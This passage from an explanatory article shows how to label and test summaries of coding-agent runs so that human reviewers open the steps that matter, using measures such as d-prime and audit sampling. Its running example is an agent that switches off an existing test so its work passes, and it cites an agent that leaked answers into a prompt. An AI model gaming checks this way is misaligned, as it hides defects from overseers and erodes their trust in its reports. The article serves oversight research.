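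Much of that reading would be about useful work by agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which agents were more likely than people to add new tests, while people were more likely to change or delete existing ones. A new test can be badly written, but it doesn't remove a check that the company already relied on, so the rule can ignore new tests and focus on existing ones.

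In the table below, the first row uses Moran's figure, and the frequencies in the other two are invented.

| What opens by default | Runs affected, out of 20 | Extra reading per day | Shows a disabled test | Shows a loosened test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to a test | 10 | 15 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Any change to an existing test | 4 | 6 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| An existing test deleted or switched off | 1 | 1.5 minutes | Yes | No |

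A loosened test still runs but accepts answers it used to reject. If the agent had changed the rounding test to ignore differences of up to a cent, the narrowest rule would have missed the change. The middle rule is probably the best choice for an invoice service. It costs $12 a day at these rates, so it pays for itself if it prevents one $500 error about every eight weeks.

A language model could look for important decisions that no rule covers, but it would miss many of them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on this. In one test, the models were given 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user gave feedback, and had to identify the decision that the user should have checked. The best model scored about 0.52 out of 1, even with the evidence arranged to help it. A model's suggestions can add to the steps that open by default,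 but they shouldn't replace a rule that a program can apply every time.

### What each choice costs

The next table applies each choice to the invoice run. It assumes that reading a step takes 90 seconds, a reader spots the disabled test 70% of the time, and reviewers open step 8 in 6% of runs when it starts closed.

| Choice | Reading time | Chance of finding the disabled test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
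| Leave every step closed | None on most runs | 4% | Everything depends on the label |
| Open all twelve by default | 18 minutes | 0% for a careful reader who stops at ten minutes | Too much to read |
| Open changes to existing tests | 1.5 minutes | 70% | Covers only dangers that someone predicted |
| Require the reviewer to open all twelve | 18 minutes | 70% if they read everything | People click without reading |
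| Open two steps at random | 3 minutes | 12% | Misses most individual defects |
| List requirements, checked by a program | About 30 seconds | Nearly certain if the list covers it | Shows nothing that isn't on the list |

The requirements list takes the least effort and works best here because a program can check whether every original test still runs. It would do much worse on a question that a person has to judge, such as whether the new invoice template is clear. The 4% in the top row would also rise if the label included what the agent had done to the test.

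These choices can be combined. The invoice service's summary could put the requirements list at the top and show any change to an existing test, plus one random step, already opened. Reading those would take three and a half minutes, and the labels and verdict would take another minute, leaving the reviewer time to open three more steps of their choice. The summary would require the reviewer to open a step only if the agent was about to send the invoices.

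## Testing whether reviewers open the right steps

The invoice example uses made-up numbers, such as the 70% chance that a reviewer who opens a bad step spots the problem. A team with a real summary can measure its own. It should start with the easiest test, which is to ask people which labels they would open. It can then watch people review runs with known problems, and finally audit the steps that reviewers leave closed in real use.

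### Labels without the steps

The label-only test needs no software. Readers get the instruction, the list of labels and a limit on how many steps they can choose, such as six out of twelve. They mark the steps they would open and briefly note why. Each list takes two or three minutes because readers see only the labels.

Experienced readers seem to start with the summaries. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gave four experts prototypes of a tool that groups a model's written reasoning under short summaries. All four read the summaries first and opened only some of the reasoning beneath them.

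Readers' reasons for marking a step matter as much as the marks, because they help show whether the reader used the labels. A reader who picks step 8 because "the agent changed the tests and then passed them" has used them, while one who writes "I always check tests" would have picked it on a sound run too. To tell these apart, the team can make two versions of the invoice run, one with the rounding test switched off and one with it on. The usual software labels both, and each reader sees only one. If readers pick step 8 equally often in both versions, its label gives them no clue to the defect.

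Marking a label takes no effort, so people will probably mark more steps than they would open. The test can show which of two sets of labels is better, but not how often reviewers would open steps.

### Reviewing runs with planted problems

In the review test, people accept or reject each run using the real summary under the real time limit. Some runs contain a planted problem and others are clean. The team should plant each problem before the software writes the labels, because a person who knows where the problem is may write a label that hints at it.

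A test needs more than one kind of defect. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some silent defects were far harder to catch than others, and piloting hadn't revealed the difference. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) had a similar problem when it compared two versions of a plug-in that explains warnings from a security scanner. The 24 participants judged whether each warning was real, and they got 41% right on one set of warnings and 64% on the other, a bigger gap than the one between the two versions. If each version of a summary is tested on different runs, a difference in results may come from the runs rather than the summaries.

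Participants in the plug-in study also had too little time. They had 15 minutes for five warnings that took a median of three and a half minutes each, so they recorded only 124 of 240 possible decisions.

The test should ask reviewers to name the wrong step as well as give a verdict. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people looked for errors in agents' work on several tasks. In three trials of one task, a cooking game, they noticed that the result was off but missed the original mistake, because the agent had carried on and they expected it to correct itself. A test that scored only the verdict could have counted those trials as successes.

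The team shouldn't tell reviewers where to look, because then the test wouldn't measure scent. *AgentGUI* reports a careful experiment that has this limitation. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two agent runs, one in AgentGUI and one in an existing dashboard. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and got 93% right compared with 80%, although one score of 50% pulled the dashboard's average down. The researchers gave them five minutes to explore each interface and included guidance in the quiz on where to find the relevant information, so that unfamiliarity with the interfaces wouldn't affect the results. The study is decent evidence about looking things up, but not about which steps a reviewer of the invoice run would open without a quiz or guidance.

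The same runs would have suited a test of scent. In one, the agent had to improve a prompt and broke its instructions by writing the answers to the practice questions into the prompt. The researchers could give a reviewer that run, ask only whether to accept it, and record whether the reviewer opened the step where the agent added the answers.

### Good labels or suspicious reviewers

The review test gives five measures:

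- **Opening rate on problem steps:** the share of steps with a planted problem that reviewers open.
- **Opening rate on clean steps:** the share of all other steps that they open, including those in runs with a problem elsewhere.
- **Detection once open:** the share of opened problem steps in which the reviewer identifies the problem.
- **Time:** minutes per run, and how long each step stays open.
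- **Confidence when wrong:** how sure reviewers are when they accept a run that has a problem.

The first two need reading together. Reviewers might open most of the problem steps because the labels are good, or because they are suspicious and open nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these explanations with a measure called d-prime:

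d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the opening rate on problem steps and F is the opening rate on clean ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. When reviewers open both kinds of step equally often, d′ is zero, and it rises as they get better at telling the two apart. A second measure, the criterion, captures how readily they open anything:

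c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A lower c means that reviewers need less reason to open a step.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, with various kinds of AI help or none. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence before answering yes, a change that measuring accuracy alone would have missed.

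Language models that check other models' work can shift in the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models judge restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors. The models caught nearly all the errors regardless of what else they were shown. But as the accompanying account of the work became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. That model would still have scored well on a test that counted only caught errors.

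The next table gives invented results for two sets of labels.

| Measure | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Problem steps opened | 45% | 70% |
| Clean steps opened | 15% | 20% |
| d′ | 0.91 | 1.37 |
| c | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Detection once open | 70% | 70% |
| Problems found | 32% | 49% |

The last row is the first row multiplied by the detection rate once a step is open. The new labels made reviewers more willing to open steps in general, but also better at choosing which ones to open. If reviewers had opened 70% of the problem steps and 35% of the clean ones, d′ would have stayed at 0.91. The team would have found just as many problems, but only because reviewers opened more steps.

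The new labels are worth the extra reading if more than about one run in 48 has a problem. On a clean run of twelve steps, reviewers open 0.6 more steps with the new labels, which costs $1.80 at $3 each. On a run with one problem, they open 0.8 more, which costs $2.40, but their chance of finding the problem rises by 17.5 percentage points, which is worth $87.50 if missing it would lose $500.

If reviewers open every problem step or none of them, z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of openings and 1 to the total number of steps, so 20 openings out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) also uses this correction.

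### How many reviews a test needs

Telling an opening rate of 45% from one of 70% takes about 58 independent observations of problem steps for each set of labels. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, with a two-sided test:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.45)² ≈ 58

Smaller improvements need far more. Telling 45% from 55% would take nearly 390 observations for each set.

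Showing that d′ has improved also takes more runs than showing that the opening rate has. If each run has one problem step and eleven clean ones, detecting a rise in d′ from 0.91 to 1.37 takes about 140 such runs for each set of labels. With only 58, a team may be able to show that reviewers open more of the problem steps without being sure that they have become better at choosing which steps to open.

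Reviews by the same person aren't independent, because some people open nearly everything. If each reviewer handles four runs with a problem, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the number of reviews needed for each set of labels grows by a factor of 1.6, from 58 to 93, which takes 24 reviewers. Most published studies of tools for checking agents are smaller. A team that can't recruit that many people should test a large change, such as naming the disabled test, and leave fine adjustments to the label-only test.

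### Four patterns and their causes

The measures can also show what to fix. These patterns are invented.

| Pattern | Problem steps opened | Clean steps opened | d′ | Detection once open | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers open very little | 12% | 2% | 0.88 | 70% | 8% |
| They open good and bad steps alike | 40% | 40% | 0 | 70% | 28% |
| They open clean steps more | 10% | 30% | −0.76 | 70% | 7% |
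| They open the right steps and miss the problem | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 20% | 14% |

The labels may be decent even when reviewers open very few steps. Here d′ is almost the same as for the old labels in the earlier example, so rewriting the labels may not be the best place to start. The steps may be slow to open, or reviewers may think they already know enough. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) suggests that collapsing can itself discourage exploration. Among people whose sources were in a collapsible display, 19% of interactions were continued exploration, compared with 32% among those with a sidebar.

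A low opening rate can mean that the summary was enough, or that reviewers didn't realise they needed more. The redesigned security plug-in put a longer explanation behind a click, and only 6 of 16 people with usable logs ever opened it. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* concludes that the short version was enough for most warnings. But people using the redesigned version got only about half of their verdicts right, counting "unsure" as wrong, so some of them may have needed the longer explanation.

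If reviewers open good and bad steps at the same rate, the labels aren't helping them choose. The team should look at opening rates by position, because reviewers may be starting at the top. If reviewers open good steps more often than bad ones, the labels on the bad steps probably make those steps look fine, and the team should compare those labels with the trace.

In the last pattern, the labels lead reviewers to the right step, but reviewers miss the problem once they open it. How long they keep the step open helps explain why. Reviewers who close step 8 after five seconds probably never reached the sixth edit, so the team should move that edit to the top. If they read for 90 seconds and still miss it, they may not know what a disabled test looks like, in which case the step needs a plainer description or a different reviewer.

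Reviewers may also notice a problem without fixing it, as participants did with the silent defect in four tasks of the coding experiment. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of methods for overseeing computer-use agents, in which the method had more effect on whether people encountered problematic actions than on whether they could correct them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that catching errors does little good if the responses available to the overseer don't work. For example, a reviewer who finds the disabled test may still approve the run if the only alternative is to abandon it.

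### Clicks, confidence and satisfaction

Total clicks are the easiest measure to collect and possibly the least informative. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface for checking AI answers against research papers. People clicked an average of 12.5 times with it, compared with 8.3 in the ordinary version. That difference could be due to chance, and *PaperTrail* notes that extra clicks may come from confusion or an inefficient interface.

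Counting checks is no better. Participants in the coding experiment made extra checks equally often in both rounds but fixed many more defects in the second, apparently because they had begun to check the right things. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably showed who had caught a defect, so a team doesn't need eye-tracking glasses.

Confidence can rise without a matching rise in accuracy. In *HANSEL* (2026), a study of a tool for checking the work of web-browsing agents, average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7, while accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, an increase that could be due to chance. People in the coding experiment were also confident about defects they had missed, and people who used the requirements list tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues grew more confident in wrong verdicts. Confidence is therefore worth recording mainly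 for the runs that reviewers get wrong, because reviewers who are confident in a wrong verdict won't ask for a second opinion.

Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness. Users rated the redesigned security plug-in's usability at 85 out of 100, compared with 77 for the old one, but the accuracy of their verdicts didn't clearly improve. Their suggested fixes may have improved, since graders judged 41% of them correct, compared with 19% for the old plug-in, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

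A test can also be too easy to show any difference. In the main study by Felder and colleagues, 18 people judged whether a model's answer was correct, using plain text or one of two visual displays. Across the three formats, they were right 17, 16 and 17 times out of 18. The displays helped people describe the model's reasoning, but the scores were already too high for a better display to improve the verdicts much.

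### What people open when they check an agent

*HANSEL* comes closest to measuring how people open the steps of an agent run. The tool picks out the web pages an agent relied on and lists them under short titles that users can expand. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, using the tool for four and an ordinary interface for the other four. The researchers coded participants' actions from screen recordings.

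People used the selected pages in all 56 trials with the tool, and 81% of visits to the grid of pages led directly to expanding one. One participant read the titles first to decide "which step I should check carefully", which is an example of following information scent. Both rates are far higher than those for search results or citations.

Several aspects of the study raised these figures. Participants had few pages to choose from, since the tool selected only about 2.4 per task in a separate evaluation. A researcher was also present throughout and had asked for correct answers. Even so, participants rarely used the full step-by-step record, which accounted for 5 of the 249 moves between parts of the screen with the tool. Those moves come only from trials that ended in a correct answer, so they exclude trials in which participants were fooled. When the agent was wrong, participants ended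 with the right answer in 19 of 28 trials with the tool and 17 of 28 without it.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a user of another trace viewer who saw three steps marked as errors and clicked on each in turn. Designers would want users to respond this way, but a silent defect has no error mark to prompt them.

None of these studies reports separate opening rates for problem steps and clean ones, so we can't calculate d′ from them. Nobody seems to have published d′ for the labels of an agent run, so a team that wants it will have to run the test itself.

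### Auditing the steps that stayed closed

The review test will probably overstate how often people open problem steps in daily work, because problems are much more common in the test than in real runs. With the new labels, and a problem in half the test runs, about one opened step in eight contains a problem. If only three real runs in 100 contain a problem, that falls to about one in 115. Reviewers who open that many steps without finding a problem are likely to start opening fewer, just as people search less when targets are rare.

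Logs from real use record which steps reviewers opened and what they reported. The logs can't show what was in the steps nobody opened, so a separate auditor has to read a random sample of those. The auditor shouldn't know the reviewer's verdict and needs more time than the reviewer had.

The figures below are invented. A company logs 10,000 runs of twelve steps each. Reviewers open 24,000 steps and report 70 problems. If they detect 70% of the problems in the steps they open, about 100 of those steps contained one. Auditors read 2,000 of the 96,000 closed steps and find four problems, which suggests about 190 in all the closed steps. Reviewers therefore opened roughly 100 of 290 problem steps, or 34%, and 20% of the clean ones. This gives a d′ of 0.44, compared with 1.37 in the review test.

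This estimate is based on only four problems, so the true total among the closed steps could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 490. That means reviewers opened between 17% and 66% of the problem steps, and even the top of that range is below the 70% in the test. The audit takes 50 hours at 90 seconds a step and costs $6,000, so a company would want to do it occasionally, after a change to the agent or the labels.

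Reviewers are right to leave the typical closed step alone, even though they miss about two-thirds of the problem steps by doing so. Only about one closed step in 500 contains a problem, so opening one at random costs $3 and is worth 70 cents on average. Rather than tell reviewers to open more steps, the company would do better to look up the labels on the four problem steps that nobody opened and find out why reviewers skipped them.
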